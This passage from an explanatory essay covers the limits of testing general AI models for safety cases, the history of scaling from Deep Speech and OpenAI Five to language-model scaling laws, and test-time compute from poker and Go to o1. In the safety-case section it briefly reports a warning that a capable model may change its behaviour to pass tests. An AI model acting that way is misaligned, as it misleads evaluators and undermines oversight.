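A robotaxi company can decide where its cars will drive, test them there and count the miles. A general assistant has no such boundary, and its developer cannot take a random sample of tasks users have not yet thought of. Miles also have no clear equivalent, since one request may take a second and another a week.

Suppose a developer tries a million prompts and gets no dangerous answers. The upper limit on the failure rate is then three per million, but only for prompts drawn the same way. At that rate, a service that handles 100 million prompts a day could give 300 dangerous answers in that time. Users will also find new uses for the model and connect it to new software. Some will search for a prompt that defeats its safeguards and share it with others, so a failure that never occurred in testing can quickly become common.

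Demonstrating safety through trouble-free operation is even less practical for catastrophes. Buhl and colleagues give an example of what a safety case might claim: a risk below one in 10 million per year of an event that kills at least 1,000 people. Demonstrating that by trouble-free operation alone would take about 30 million years. Buhl and colleagues also warn that a capable model may change its behaviour to pass a test, which would make even a large and varied set of tests misleading.

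Extrapolating from tests would be safer if researchers understood how models apply what they have learned to new situations. Pachocki says they have no satisfactory theory of this, and that smarter models end up in settings less and less like their training. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), for example, reports that when OpenAI staff began using a model built for long tasks, it failed in new ways that tests before deployment had missed. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures and added monitoring before it restored limited use.

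### The case for keeping safety cases

Buhl and colleagues accept that nobody can examine every risk of a system with open-ended uses. One remedy they suggest is to write separate safety cases for particular applications. This would bring back something like a car's operational design domain, but it would give up some of the breadth that makes a general model valuable. The developer would also have to stop people from using the model for anything else.

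They also want developers to keep updating each case. In their example, the case allows for a year of expected improvements in how people prompt the model and in the software around it. If the model improves by more than that, the developer has to write a new case. OpenAI responded to its long-running model in a similar way, but it had the advantage of seeing the failures during limited use inside the company. A developer that releases a model's parameters for anyone to download cannot withdraw them later.

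Buhl and colleagues say a developer should not release a dangerous system if it can't make an adequate safety case for it. On this view, the weakness of the statistics is a reason to hold back the model, not an objection to safety cases. That is a good answer in principle, but it depends on someone being willing to reject a bad case. Pachocki wants mandatory safety standards for further development, enforced by outside auditors, governments or international bodies.

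The AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt objects for a different reason. He thinks safety cases have bad effects on how people reason, and that developers should concentrate on gathering evidence. Goemans and colleagues argue that even an imperfect case makes hidden assumptions explicit and shows where people disagree. Feakins and colleagues partly agree with Greenblatt about AI safety cases, which they think could become "paper safety", documents that merely approve a decision already made. In their view, AI developers have borrowed the name but left out much of the practice. Engineers make an aircraft safe through careful choices throughout its design, and test flights are only one part of the evidence, whereas AI safety cases rely mostly on tests of a finished model.

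They propose starting the safety case before training and maintaining it until the system is retired. Developers could, for instance, change pretraining to limit what a model learns about weapons. Before building a model whose reasoning people can't read, they could consider the dangers of that design. This would give them evidence that does not depend on sampling every possible use. But aircraft engineers can usually predict how a change to a wing will affect the aircraft, whereas Pachocki describes AI as "grown more than designed" and says large training runs sometimes surprise the people who run them.

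## Training at larger scale, from speech recognition and Dota 2 to language models

Researchers can try to improve an AI system by inventing a new method or by running an existing one with more data, parameters and computing power. In the 2010s, some began to try scaling up first. They learned to do this in narrow projects, notably speech recognition at the Chinese internet company Baidu and the video game Dota 2 at OpenAI. OpenAI then applied the practice to language models.

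### Deep Speech

In 2014 most speech recognition systems were still chains of parts that specialists had designed separately, including a dictionary of the sounds in each word. In *Deep Speech* (2014), Awni Hannun and colleagues at Baidu's Silicon Valley laboratory replaced most of the chain with one neural network that turned sound into letters. Without a dictionary, the network had to learn pronunciation from examples, so the team collected 5,000 hours of speech from 9,600 people. They also mixed background noise into the recordings to make them more varied.

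*Deep Speech 2* (2015) used 11,940 hours of English speech and 9,400 hours of Mandarin, and much the same design worked for both languages. Training the English network on more of the data lowered its word error rate, from about 29 per cent with 120 hours to 14 per cent with 1,200 hours and 8.5 per cent with all of it.

One graphics chip (GPU) would have needed three to six weeks to train each network, so the team divided the work, usually among 8 or 16 GPUs. Each GPU held a full copy of the network and used its own share of the recordings to calculate a gradient, a list of small changes to the parameters that would reduce the errors. The GPUs then had to combine their gradients before the next step to keep the copies identical. Sending all the gradients to one machine would have created a bottleneck.

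Baidu used a method from supercomputing called ring all-reduce. The n processors form a ring, and each cuts its gradient into n pieces. At each step, every processor passes one piece to its neighbour, which adds its own figures. After n − 1 steps, each processor holds the total for one piece. The processors then pass these totals round the ring for another n − 1 steps, until each has the whole sum. The amount that each one sends is:

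data sent = 2 × (n − 1)/n × size of the gradient

Each processor sends 1.75 times the size of the gradient when there are 8 processors and 1.99 times when there are 256, so adding processors hardly increases how much each one sends. With 256 processors, a central machine would have to receive 255 gradients from the others.

Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, worked on Deep Speech 2. He told the podcaster Lex Fridman in 2024 that, as a newcomer to the field, he had tried increasing the size of the network, the amount of data and the length of training, and that the results kept improving. He and his colleagues did not measure the effect precisely, and at first he thought it might be peculiar to speech recognition.

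### Error curves at Baidu

Joel Hestness and other researchers at Baidu measured it after Amodei had left. For *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017), they trained networks on different amounts of data for speech recognition, image classification, translation and language modelling. In all four, the error followed a power law over a wide range:

error ≈ a × m^(−b)

Here m is the number of training examples, and a and b are constants for the task. The exponent b was about 0.3 for speech and about 0.07 for some language models. Ten times as much data therefore cut the error by about half in speech (10^(−0.3) ≈ 0.5), but by only about 15% in language (10^(−0.07) ≈ 0.85). A team could train a few small networks, draw the line through their errors and estimate the error with a much larger dataset.

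The line holds only over a middle range of dataset sizes. With very little data, a network does no better than guessing, and with enough data the error must level off, because some recordings are unclear. Within a task, the better designs that Hestness and colleagues tried lowered the line but hardly changed its slope.

That result can support either gathering more data, which keeps reducing the error, or looking for a new design, which reduces it once. But where the error falls as slowly with added data as it did for language, a design that cuts it by 15 per cent helps as much as ten times the data.

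### Why OpenAI chose Dota 2

In Dota 2, two teams of five players each defend a base, and a team wins by destroying the main building in the other team's base. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes why the game is hard for a program. A game lasts about 45 minutes, and the system made some 20,000 decisions in that time, compared with about 150 moves in a game of Go. Most of the map is hidden, and at a typical moment the system chose among 8,000 to 80,000 possible actions.

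OpenAI expected these difficulties to require new ideas, such as hierarchical reinforcement learning, in which one part of a system sets goals for another. After the final match in 2019, it explained that it had picked a problem that seemed beyond existing algorithms. But the team ended up using an existing algorithm, PPO, and running it on far more machines.

The system played a somewhat limited version of Dota 2. It could play 17 of the 117 characters, known as heroes, and hand-written rules determined which items it bought. It also received lists of numbers describing the game instead of the picture on the screen. Berner and colleagues wanted to study strategy rather than vision, and drawing every frame would have multiplied the computation required.

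### Learning by self-play

In self-play a system practises against copies of itself, so it always has an opponent of about its own strength. OpenAI's system began with random parameters and no records of human games. In its first games the heroes wandered aimlessly, and after several days they were using basic human strategies. A system that plays only its latest version can forget how to beat older ones, so OpenAI's system played a fifth of its games against earlier versions.

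One weakness of self-play is that a program may never meet situations that people would create. According to OpenAI (2018), an early one-on-one version beat other programs in March 2017 but became confused against people. The team then randomly varied the heroes' health, speed and starting level during training, and the program began to beat people too.

The final result alone was a poor training signal because it came so late, so the team also rewarded things human players track, such as gold and kills. In a test on the one-on-one game, a version rewarded only for winning learned about ten times more slowly and reached a lower level. For the team game, the researchers first rewarded each hero mainly for its own success, then gradually shifted the weight to the team's average success.

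By June 2018 the system ran on 256 GPUs and 128,000 ordinary processor cores. The cores ran thousands of games at once, adding up to 180 years of play a day, while the GPUs updated the network. Training gave less weight to later rewards, but the team could now discount them more slowly. In the latest run, the researchers had raised the delay at which a reward counted for half its value from 46 seconds to five minutes. The longest such delay in the paper that introduced PPO was half a second.

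### Wins and losses

The first public win came in August 2017, in the much simpler one-on-one version of Dota 2. Morris (2017) reported in *Fortune* that OpenAI's program beat the professional Danylo "Dendi" Ishutin two matches in a row at the game's annual tournament.

The five-hero system, OpenAI Five, reached the level of strong amateurs the next June. In August 2018 it beat a team of retired professionals two games to one. It lost the third game after the audience chose heroes that favoured the human side, according to PCGamesN's *Dota 2 pros beaten 2-1 by an AI*. Later that month it lost both of its games against professionals at the annual tournament.

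On 13 April 2019 OpenAI Five beat the reigning world champions, OG, by two games to none. OpenAI then let the public play against it for four days, partly to see whether anyone could find a trick that reliably beat it. It won 99.4 per cent of 7,257 games, or 99.0 per cent excluding the 3,140 that its opponents abandoned. Twenty-nine teams beat it at least once.

OpenAI attributed the improvement since the losses of August 2018 to eight times as much training computation. But the team also kept revising the system during those months, so the comparison does not show how much of the improvement came from computation alone.

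Extra training did not solve every problem, even within Dota 2. Going from five heroes to 18 had barely slowed learning, so the team expected to add more easily and spent several weeks training with up to 25. The new heroes reached about the 95th percentile of human players but were improving too slowly to be ready for the match against OG, and OpenAI had not had time to find out why. If adding heroes to the same game could slow learning, nobody could assume that the same method would work on a different kind of task.

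### Changing a network in mid-training

Dota 2's developer, Valve, updated the game about every two weeks, and the researchers kept improving their own code. Each major change would normally have meant restarting training, so they altered the trained network to fit the new version and play as well as before. They called this surgery.

To give the network one more fact about the game, such as whether a hero is standing under falling projectiles, an engineer adds an input for it and sets all its connections to zero. The network then behaves exactly as before, and further training strengthens the connections if the fact is useful. Engineers can enlarge a layer in a similar way, by adding units whose outgoing connections start at zero. For some changes to the game, the team could preserve the network's behavior only approximately.

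The team performed more than 20 surgeries in ten months, including one that adapted the system to a new version of the game eight days before the match with OG. To estimate how much time surgery had saved, the researchers trained a second network, Rerun, from scratch on the final version of everything, which took two months. At that rate, restarting after each of about 20 major changes would have taken roughly 40 months, although in practice the team would have made fewer changes.

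Surgery also had a drawback. Rerun won more than 98 per cent of its games against the final OpenAI Five, with about a fifth as much computation. Part of the difference is that OpenAI Five had trained for months on older versions of the game and the code, but its skill had also plateaued at a lower level. Berner and colleagues see little need for surgery when the task is fixed from the start.

### How much of the work was engineering

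Participants in the Dota project agree that engineering took up most of their time. Team member Szymon Sidor said in a November 2017 interview for Y Combinator, the start-up investor, that scaling up an algorithm they already had was usually the fastest way to improve. He thought a good engineer was much more valuable to the team than someone who spent months on exotic models. OpenAI later said that most of its research effort went into achieving and using greater scale. The work wasn't routine, and another member, Susan Zhang, says in the Computer History Museum's *Playing Games With AI* that "we were flying by the seat of our pants."

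Much of this effort went into keeping the data fresh. At first, each machine played a whole game before sending any data to the GPUs. By then the data could be hours old, and the network had changed so much that training on that data was often useless or harmful. In small tests, data only a few minutes old still slowed training significantly. The final system sent a piece of each game after about 30 seconds of play. Reusing the same data two or three times could halve the speed of learning.

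Using more machines gave diminishing returns. When Berner and colleagues processed eight times as much data in each update, the system reached a given level of skill only about 2.5 times faster. They note that this was early in training and that the gain may grow as the problem gets harder. They also found that good data mattered even more than the amount of computation.

Simple mistakes went unnoticed for a surprisingly long time. The version of OpenAI Five that beat amateur Dota 2 teams in 2018 had a bug that heavily penalised heroes for reaching level 25. Training at larger scale can hide such errors as well as overcome them, because developers have little reason to look for faults while a system is improving.

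Like Baidu, the Dota team used all-reduce to combine gradients. Andrew Gibiansky, who had published an explanation of Baidu's version in 2017, commented on a draft of OpenAI's 2018 post about the project. The Dota team could have learned the method from Baidu through him, but this is weak evidence that they did, since both teams could have taken it from supercomputing.

### From Dota 2 to a robot hand

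The team had built its training system, Rapid, to work with many reinforcement learning tasks. OpenAI soon used it to teach a robot hand to turn a block to a requested position. *Learning Dexterity* (2018) reported that 6,144 processor cores and eight GPUs had given the hand about 100 years of simulated practice in 50 hours. The researchers randomly varied friction, weight and other properties in the simulation so that the real world would seem like one more variation. The Dota team was using a similar method at the same time.

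OpenAI trained a robot hand with the same system and algorithm it had used for Dota 2, which is strong evidence of transfer because the two tasks are very different. In October 2019 the hand solved a Rubik's Cube, though it succeeded only about a fifth of the time on the hardest scrambles. By 2021 OpenAI had closed its robotics group. Wojciech Zaremba, one of the group's leaders, said the company could progress faster in fields with plenty of data.

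OpenAI said in 2019 that its methods needed amounts of experience that could be impractical outside a game or simulation. Language models avoided this problem because a laboratory could enlarge their training data without building a simulator.

### A change of strategy at OpenAI

Emails from 2016 and 2017 show how quickly opinions about computing power changed. In February 2016 Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, told Elon Musk that large computing clusters were well worth having but mattered less than powerful ideas. In June 2017 he attributed 95 per cent of progress to the ability to run big experiments quickly. A month later he wanted to expand from 600 GPUs to 5,000 as soon as possible.

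OpenAI (2024) published these emails during its legal dispute with Musk, partly to show that it had needed far more money than a charity could easily raise, and it chose which ones to release. Still, Sutskever wrote them at the time, so they are better evidence of what he then believed than his later recollections would be.

His confidence also came from work outside Dota. He noted that Facebook had trained an image network on 256 GPUs with almost no loss of efficiency, and that Google had used about 100 times the usual amount of computing to design a classifier. In the same email, he wrongly predicted that robotics would be "completely solved" within three years.

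Pachocki, who worked on Dota 2, gave a similar account in September 2026. He wrote that around 2017 OpenAI saw consistent returns to scale in several projects. It then sought much more computing power than it had planned and concentrated on a few research directions that could use it. His examples are self-play, robotics and recurrent networks trained on language. He considers the language work the most notable in retrospect, because it led to the GPT models.

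In April 2017, Alec Radford and colleagues described one of these language networks, which they had trained to predict the next character in 82 million Amazon reviews. One of its units tracked whether a review was positive, though nobody had labelled the reviews for that purpose. The system was narrow because it was trained only on reviews, but it had learned something about their meaning from prediction alone.

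Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, gave the game more importance when he testified in May 2026 in Musk's lawsuit. According to Lawler and Lopatto (2026), who covered the trial for The Verge, he said that Pachocki trained the first Dota bot on 16 processor cores. Brockman said the team doubled the number of cores every week, and the bot became twice as good each time. He had expected the gains to peter out, but they never did.

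Sutskever's June 2017 email supports part of this account, since by then each experiment used more than 1,000 cores, six doublings from 16. Brockman's claim of "twice as good" is harder to check, and the team's later measurements show diminishing returns from larger batches. He was also testifying nine years after the events, in a case about OpenAI's own conduct. His testimony is good evidence of the lesson he drew from Dota but weak evidence of how large the gains were.

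The lesson had financial consequences for OpenAI, which in March 2019 created OpenAI LP, a company that could take investment. The next month, after the win over OG, Brockman told *Fortune* reporter Vanian (2019) that OpenAI would need to raise billions of dollars.

### Amodei's memo

Amodei had moved to OpenAI by then, and brought the impression he had formed at Baidu. He wrote a memo called "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis", in which he argued that clever techniques matter much less than people think. He described it to the podcaster Patel in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, dating it to 2017 but also saying that GPT-1, OpenAI's first GPT model, had just come out. GPT-1 came out in June 2018, so one of those memories must be wrong.

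The memo listed about seven things that do matter:

- the amount of computing power
- the amount of data
- the quality and breadth of the data
- the length of training
- a goal that can keep driving improvement, such as predicting text or winning a game
- two technical conditions, both to do with keeping the calculations stable

The memo's idea applied to narrow and general systems alike, not just to language models. Amodei mentions robotics, Go and Dota as other projects of the time that suggested the same thing. A laboratory could therefore act on the idea without knowing which project would matter most.

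The third item matters most for the step from narrow to general AI. OpenAI had trained GPT-1 on unpublished books, and Amodei recalls that models trained on such narrow collections did not generalise well to other kinds of text. Generalisation improved when OpenAI trained GPT-2 on pages from across the web. A game-playing system can become superhuman by practising one game for longer, but that practice does not teach it unrelated tasks such as translating French. For language models to generalise, OpenAI had to make the training data broader as well as larger.

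Patel raised an objection to this approach, based on a possible reading of the reinforcement learning researcher Rich Sutton. The objection is that a system with the core of human learning wouldn't need billions of dollars' worth of data and special practice tasks to learn to use a spreadsheet. Amodei conceded that models need far more text than people do, and called this a genuine puzzle. He thinks it probably doesn't matter, because training may be closer to a mixture of evolution and learning than to one person's education. The comparison with a person may be unfair for that reason, but a more efficient method might still exist.

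### What OpenAI reused for language

There is less evidence that language models inherited code from Dota. OpenAI Five was a recurrent network, which carries a memory from one moment to the next. GPT-1 and its successors were transformers, a design from Google that processes many words at once. Rapid's thousands of game simulators were no use for training on text. Ziegler and colleagues used PPO2 rather than Rapid for their 2019 experiment.

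Some code also moved from language modeling to Dota 2. The Dota team sped up its GPU calculations with blocksparse, a library that Scott Gray, Radford and Durk Kingma had released in 2017 and demonstrated on models of text and images. Gray later worked on both OpenAI Five and GPT-3.

Surgery, which dealt with a task that changed every two weeks, was less useful for language models because predicting the next word remains the same task however much text a developer adds. OpenAI trained GPT-2 and GPT-3 from scratch.

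A way of planning experiments did pass from narrow projects to language models. In *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training* (2018), Sam McCandlish, Jared Kaplan, Amodei and the Dota team studied how many examples a system should process before each update. They measured how much the gradients from different examples differ. Averaging over more examples helps when the gradients differ a lot, but when they are mostly similar, a small batch already gives a good estimate and extra processors are wasted. They tested this measure on tasks from reading handwritten digits to Dota 2. Kaplan, McCandlish and Amodei then used it when they studied language models, which makes this the best-documented link between the two kinds of project.

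### A power law for language models

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) did for language models what Hestness and colleagues had done for several narrower tasks, with far more computing power and a wider range of model sizes. The error is the loss, which measures how improbable the model found the word that actually came next. If data and training time do not hold the model back, the law is:

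L(N) = (N_c / N)^0.076

N is the number of parameters, excluding those that only encode the vocabulary, and N_c is a constant. Ten times as many parameters multiply the loss by 10^(−0.076), about 0.84, a cut of 16 per cent. A model with a loss of 3 would on average give the right word a probability of about 5 per cent. Cutting that loss by 16 per cent, to 2.52, would raise the probability to about 8 per cent.

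Halving the loss would take about 9,000 times as many parameters. But the gains were predictable across a huge range of model sizes, so OpenAI could estimate a model's loss before paying to train it. The law does not predict what a model will be able to do, such as whether one with a loss of 2.52 could solve arithmetic problems or write a passable poem.

Kaplan's team also calculated that a developer with ten times the computing power should make the model about 5.4 times as large but use only 1.9 times as much training data. GPT-3 was consistent with this advice, with 175 billion parameters but only about 300 billion tokens (words and parts of words) of training text.

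In 2022, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind revised this advice in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They trained more than 400 models and concluded that model size and training data should grow equally, each by about 3.2 times when compute increases tenfold. Part of the earlier error came from how Kaplan's team scheduled training. Developers usually make smaller updates to a model as training proceeds, but Kaplan's team had not adjusted this reduction to the length of each run, so shorter runs performed worse than they could have.

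Hoffmann's team tested the new rule with Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens of text. DeepMind's earlier Gopher had four times as many parameters but was trained on far less text, with about the same amount of computing. Chinchilla did better on nearly every test, including MMLU, where it scored 67.5 per cent to Gopher's 60. Developers had kept the practice of enlarging a known method, but for two years they had put too much of the added computing into larger models and too little into more training data.

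### Computing power or better algorithms?

Pachocki still regards computing power as the main driver of progress. He accepts that OpenAI's researchers have found new algorithms, but thinks they found them largely while scaling up. In his view, progress in algorithms tends to follow access to computing power.

But Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that better algorithms have driven most of the recent growth in models' abilities. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some of the best models available, with fewer than 10^26 operations. Outsiders had usually overestimated the number of operations. Kaplan nevertheless called computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

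The two positions are closer than they look, because a laboratory uses computing power both to train the model it releases and to run the experiments that show how to train it. Kaplan's figures cover the first use. If new algorithms come from large numbers of experiments, a model can need relatively little computing power for its final training run and still depend on the large amount used in those experiments. The remaining dispute is whether researchers with much smaller computers could have found the same algorithms. Neither man is neutral, since each is describing his own company's strategy.

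The same question had come up on a small scale in the Dota project. Rerun matched OpenAI Five with about a fifth of the computation, using improved methods that the researchers had learned by training OpenAI Five for ten months. Berner and colleagues say they could not have trained Rerun without those lessons.

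## More computing per answer, from poker and Go to reasoning models

A developer can also use extra computing power after training, by letting a system calculate for longer before it answers. Researchers call this test-time compute. It made poker and Go programs superhuman, and in 2024 it became the basis of o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. The clearest link between the games and o1 is Noam Brown, who built poker programs as a doctoral student and later worked on o1.

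### Claudico's lookup table

In two-player no-limit Texas hold 'em, each player has two hidden cards and can bet any amount up to all their chips. In April and May 2015, four leading professionals each played 20,000 hands at a Pittsburgh casino against Claudico, a program by Brown, Sam Ganzfried and Tuomas Sandholm of Carnegie Mellon University. Ganzfried (2015) reports in *My Reflections on the First Man vs. Machine No-Limit Texas Hold 'em* that the professionals won by 9.16 big blinds per 100 hands.

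The professionals beat Claudico by 732,713 chips over 80,000 hands, or about 9.2 big blinds per 100 hands. The big blind is a compulsory bet at the start of each hand, in this case 100 chips, and players use it as a unit to compare games with different stakes. Doug Polk, one of the professionals, had once beaten another professional by a much larger margin, 24.67 big blinds per 100 hands. To reduce luck, the organisers dealt each set of cards twice, with the human and computer hands swapped. Even so, the result fell short of the usual 95 per cent threshold for statistical significance.

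Claudico did most of its calculation before the match. The full game has too many situations to solve, so the team solved a smaller version, with similar hands grouped into "buckets" and only a few bet sizes. This took several months on 961 processor cores. During play, the program mostly looked up the stored answer. If an opponent bet an amount that the smaller version didn't include, Claudico treated it as a nearby amount that it did. In one hand, this rounding made Claudico count its own bets as about 7,000 chips instead of nearly 10,000, so it folded when it should have played on.

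### Twenty seconds of calculation

In a talk at Stanford, Brown recalled that his programs acted almost instantly, while the professionals might take five minutes over a hard decision. He wondered how much a program would gain from the same time to think. His account simplifies slightly, since Claudico already calculated its strategy live in the last betting round. Polk told Ganzfried he thought this was the strongest part of its play.

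Search, or calculating ahead during play, is harder in poker than in chess. A chess program needs to consider only the current position and what could follow. *Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (Brown and Sandholm, 2017) uses a coin game to explain why this fails when information is hidden. Player 1 sees how a coin landed, then either sells it or challenges player 2 to guess. Selling earns player 1 50 cents if the coin landed heads and costs 50 cents if it landed tails. A wrong guess earns player 1 a dollar, and a right guess costs player 1 a dollar. With these payoffs, player 2 should guess heads a quarter of the time. If the sale values for heads and tails were swapped, player 2 should guess heads three-quarters of the time. The guessing game is the same in both cases, so a program that examined only the guessing game could not find the right strategy.

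Brown and Sandholm therefore kept a precomputed strategy for the whole game, which they called a blueprint. When a hand reached its later rounds, the program solved a much more detailed version of the rest of the hand. It used the blueprint to estimate what the opponent could have earned by playing differently earlier, and looked for a strategy that gave the opponent no reason to prefer reaching this point. It could also work out a reply to the opponent's exact bet instead of rounding it.

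They measured the benefit by exploitability, which is how much more a strategy would lose to a perfect opponent than the best possible strategy would. Brown said at Stanford that using 100 times as many buckets had halved exploitability, while search had cut it to about a seventh. Extrapolating from the bucket results, he estimated that a model would have to be about 100,000 times as large to match the benefit of search. According to VentureBeat, he told a conference in 2024 that he had thought the result was a bug, and that the search had taken just 20 seconds per hand.

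The published results come from three cut-down poker games, small enough to measure exploitability exactly. The figures are in thousandths of a big blind per hand, and lower is better:

| Game | 200 buckets, no search | Most buckets tested, no search | 200 buckets, best search method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn Hold'em | 685 | 346 (20,000 buckets) | 113 |
| Small Flop Hold'em | 89 | 9.1 (30,000 buckets) | 9.6 |
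| Large Flop Hold'em | 284 | 41 (30,000 buckets) | 49 |

The Turn Hold'em result fits Brown's figure of 100,000. Search cut exploitability sixfold, or about 2.6 halvings. If each halving takes 100 times as many buckets, matching search would take about 150,000 times as many. But in the two flop games, using 150 times as many buckets worked slightly better than adding search. Turn Hold'em is probably the best guide to full Texas hold 'em, which is larger than any of the three games. Still, Brown's figure is an extrapolation far beyond any model he tested, and it depends heavily on the game.

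### Libratus

In January 2017 Brown and Sandholm's new program, Libratus, played 120,000 hands against four professionals and won by 14.7 big blinds per 100 hands, beating each of them individually. Brown and Sandholm (2017) describe three parts: a blueprint, live search from the third betting round onwards, and a program that ran overnight to work out replies to bet sizes the professionals had used. The match therefore does not show how much of the improvement came from search.

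A test against Baby Tartanian8, the best earlier poker program, separates the effect of search from that of the blueprint. Libratus lost by 0.8 big blinds per 100 hands when it used only its blueprint, a result within the margin of error, and won by 6.3 when it also used search.

Brown gave several reasons why poker researchers had neglected search. Most of the researchers came from game theory and reinforcement learning, not from chess or Go. Search also made experiments slower and more expensive. The annual computer poker competition limited how much computing a program could use during play, so this benchmark discouraged the method that worked best against people. Another team independently developed a similar method for its program DeepStack at about the same time as Brown and Sandholm.

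### Search in Go

Go programs already used search, and DeepMind combined it with neural networks. Its program AlphaGo, which beat the champion Lee Sedol in March 2016, first learned to predict the moves of human experts. The next version, AlphaGo Zero, started from random play and used no human games. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (2017), describe a cycle with four steps:

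1. A network looks at the board, gives each possible move a probability and estimates who will win.
2. A method called Monte Carlo tree search explores sequences of moves, favouring those that the network rates highly, that have led to good positions or that it has seldom tried. It ran 1,600 of these simulations per move, in about 0.4 seconds.
3. The program chooses its move mainly by how often the search tried each one. It plays both sides until the game ends and the rules determine the winner.
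4. Training adjusts the network so that its move probabilities come closer to the search's choices, and its estimates closer to the actual results. The improved network then guides the next round of searches.

The search usually finds better moves than the network suggests, so the network can keep learning from it. After three days and 4.9 million games, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to none against the version that had defeated Lee.

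DeepMind then trained a larger network for 40 days and tested it with and without search. With five seconds of search per move, it had an Elo rating of 5,185. Without search, when it played the network's most probable move, its rating fell to 3,055. The version that beat Lee was rated 3,739, so the network alone would be expected to win about 2 per cent of games against it.

Brown's rule of thumb is that doubling a Go network's size and training adds about 120 Elo points. He calculated that the network would need about 100,000 times as much of both to play as well without search as it does with it. This is similar to his poker figure, but it extends a trend well beyond the evidence. The comparison also understates the value of search, because the network had learned from search throughout its training.

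DeepMind's next program, AlphaZero, used the same method for chess, the Japanese game shogi and Go. Earlier chess programs needed "significant human effort" to adapt to other problems, according to *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017). AlphaZero was much more general, but it still needed exact rules and a board that both players could see, so its tree search would not have worked in poker.

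### Brown's move to OpenAI

After his doctorate, Brown joined Meta and helped build Cicero, a program that plays Diplomacy, a board game in which players negotiate alliances in private. Cicero chose its moves by planning ahead and used a language model to discuss them with other players. It ranked in the top 10 per cent of human players, but its language model was small and sometimes contradicted its earlier messages.

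In February 2023, while still at Meta, Brown told a podcast by the AI company Imbue that developers were spending more and more on training language models, while the cost of producing an answer stayed fixed. At Stanford, he noted that poker and Go each used a specialised form of search, and that nobody had a truly general one. He joined OpenAI later in 2023, so he had applied the lesson from games to language models before he worked on o1, and his later account isn't just hindsight.

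The idea had other sources besides Brown, though. In Latent Space's *Scaling Test Time Compute to Multi-Agent Civilizations* (2025), he said he had expected a general method to take a long time until Ilya Sutskever persuaded him it might not be so hard. The podcast's hosts add an unconfirmed report that Sutskever had explored test-time compute at OpenAI in 2021. Hunter Lightman, another member of the o1 team, had spent most of his two and a half years at OpenAI trying to make language models better at mathematics. Brown's testimony is good evidence that he brought the lesson from poker, but it is weaker evidence that OpenAI would not have discovered it without him.

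### o1 and its curves

OpenAI released an early version of o1 in September 2024. The company had trained it with reinforcement learning to write a long chain of thought, text that works through a problem before the final answer. In Sequoia Capital's *Noam Brown, Ilge Akkaya & Hunter Lightman of OpenAI's o1 Research Team*, Lightman recalls that an early model trained this way beat all the special-purpose systems his colleagues had built for mathematics. When the model got stuck, it wrote that something was wrong and tried another approach. He had not expected a program that predicts one word after another to do this.

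OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) includes two graphs of o1's accuracy on AIME, a difficult mathematics exam for American school pupils. One plots accuracy against the computing used in training, and the other against the computing used per answer. Accuracy rises steadily in both, but the computing scale is logarithmic, so each equal step along it multiplies the amount of computing.

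OpenAI also improved the results by generating several answers to each question:

| Method | Average score on the 2024 AIME |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12% |
| o1, one answer | 74% |
| o1, most common of 64 answers | 83% |
| o1, best of 1,000 answers according to a learned scoring model | 93% |

More computing helped with some tasks more than others. People strongly preferred an early version of o1 to GPT-4o for mathematics, coding and data analysis, but not for some writing tasks.

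### What o1 left behind

The practice of using more computing for each answer carried over from games to o1, but the algorithms that did this in poker and Go did not. A tree search lists the legal moves, tries one, returns to the earlier position and tries another, recording how each turned out. o1 writes a single chain of text, and can abandon an approach partway through by writing that it will try something else. One of Latent Space's hosts mentions that the Chinese company DeepSeek tried Monte Carlo tree search for its own reasoning model and found it of little use.

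Brown uses "search" more broadly to mean any way of getting a better answer from more computing, and by that definition a chain of thought is similar to search. But OpenAI has disclosed little about how it trained o1, so outsiders cannot check whether any more specific technique came from games.

Google DeepMind kept more of AlphaZero in AlphaProof, a system it announced in July 2024. AlphaProof used a language model to propose steps in a proof and AlphaZero's method to search among them. It wrote its proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, so mathematics became rather like a game with exact rules. Together with a separate geometry system, it solved four of the six problems at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a score equivalent to a silver medal. People first had to translate the problems into Lean, and some solutions took up to three days.

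A year later, a version of DeepMind's general-purpose model Gemini solved five of the six problems, enough for a gold medal. It worked in ordinary language within the contestants' time limit and explored several lines of reasoning in parallel. DeepMind's initial approach had been much closer to game search than OpenAI's, but by 2025 both companies were getting their results from models that reasoned in ordinary text.

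### A capable model and a way to judge answers

Brown told Latent Space that extra reasoning helps only if the underlying model is already fairly capable. He thinks it would have done almost nothing for GPT-2, just as a pigeon would not get better at chess by thinking for a thousand years. AlphaGo Zero, by contrast, could start from random play because every game produced a winner to learn from. A weak language model may fail every attempt at a hard problem, so training would have no success to reinforce.

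Extra reasoning also can't supply a missing fact. Brown's example is the capital of Bhutan, which a person either knows or doesn't. Extra reasoning helps most when an answer is hard to find but easy to check, as in sudoku, where anyone can tell whether a completed grid is right.

Critics have argued that reasoning models will improve mainly at mathematics and programming, where answers can be checked automatically. Brown's counterexample is Deep Research, an OpenAI tool that searches the web and writes reports. No rule determines which report is best, but Brown says people can tell good reports from mediocre ones, which is enough to improve the model. The tool shows that reasoning models can be useful without an automatic check. Its popularity is weaker evidence that the reports are accurate, since readers, like OpenAI's labellers, can miss errors in fluent text.

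Another practice from Go, self-play, is harder to transfer. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, self-play can lead towards a strategy that doesn't lose on average to any opponent. Brown says this guarantee isn't useful outside such games, and that the same kind of self-play in mathematics would produce strange behaviour. For example, two copies of a model could set each other difficult but pointless problems.

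### Ten thousand agents

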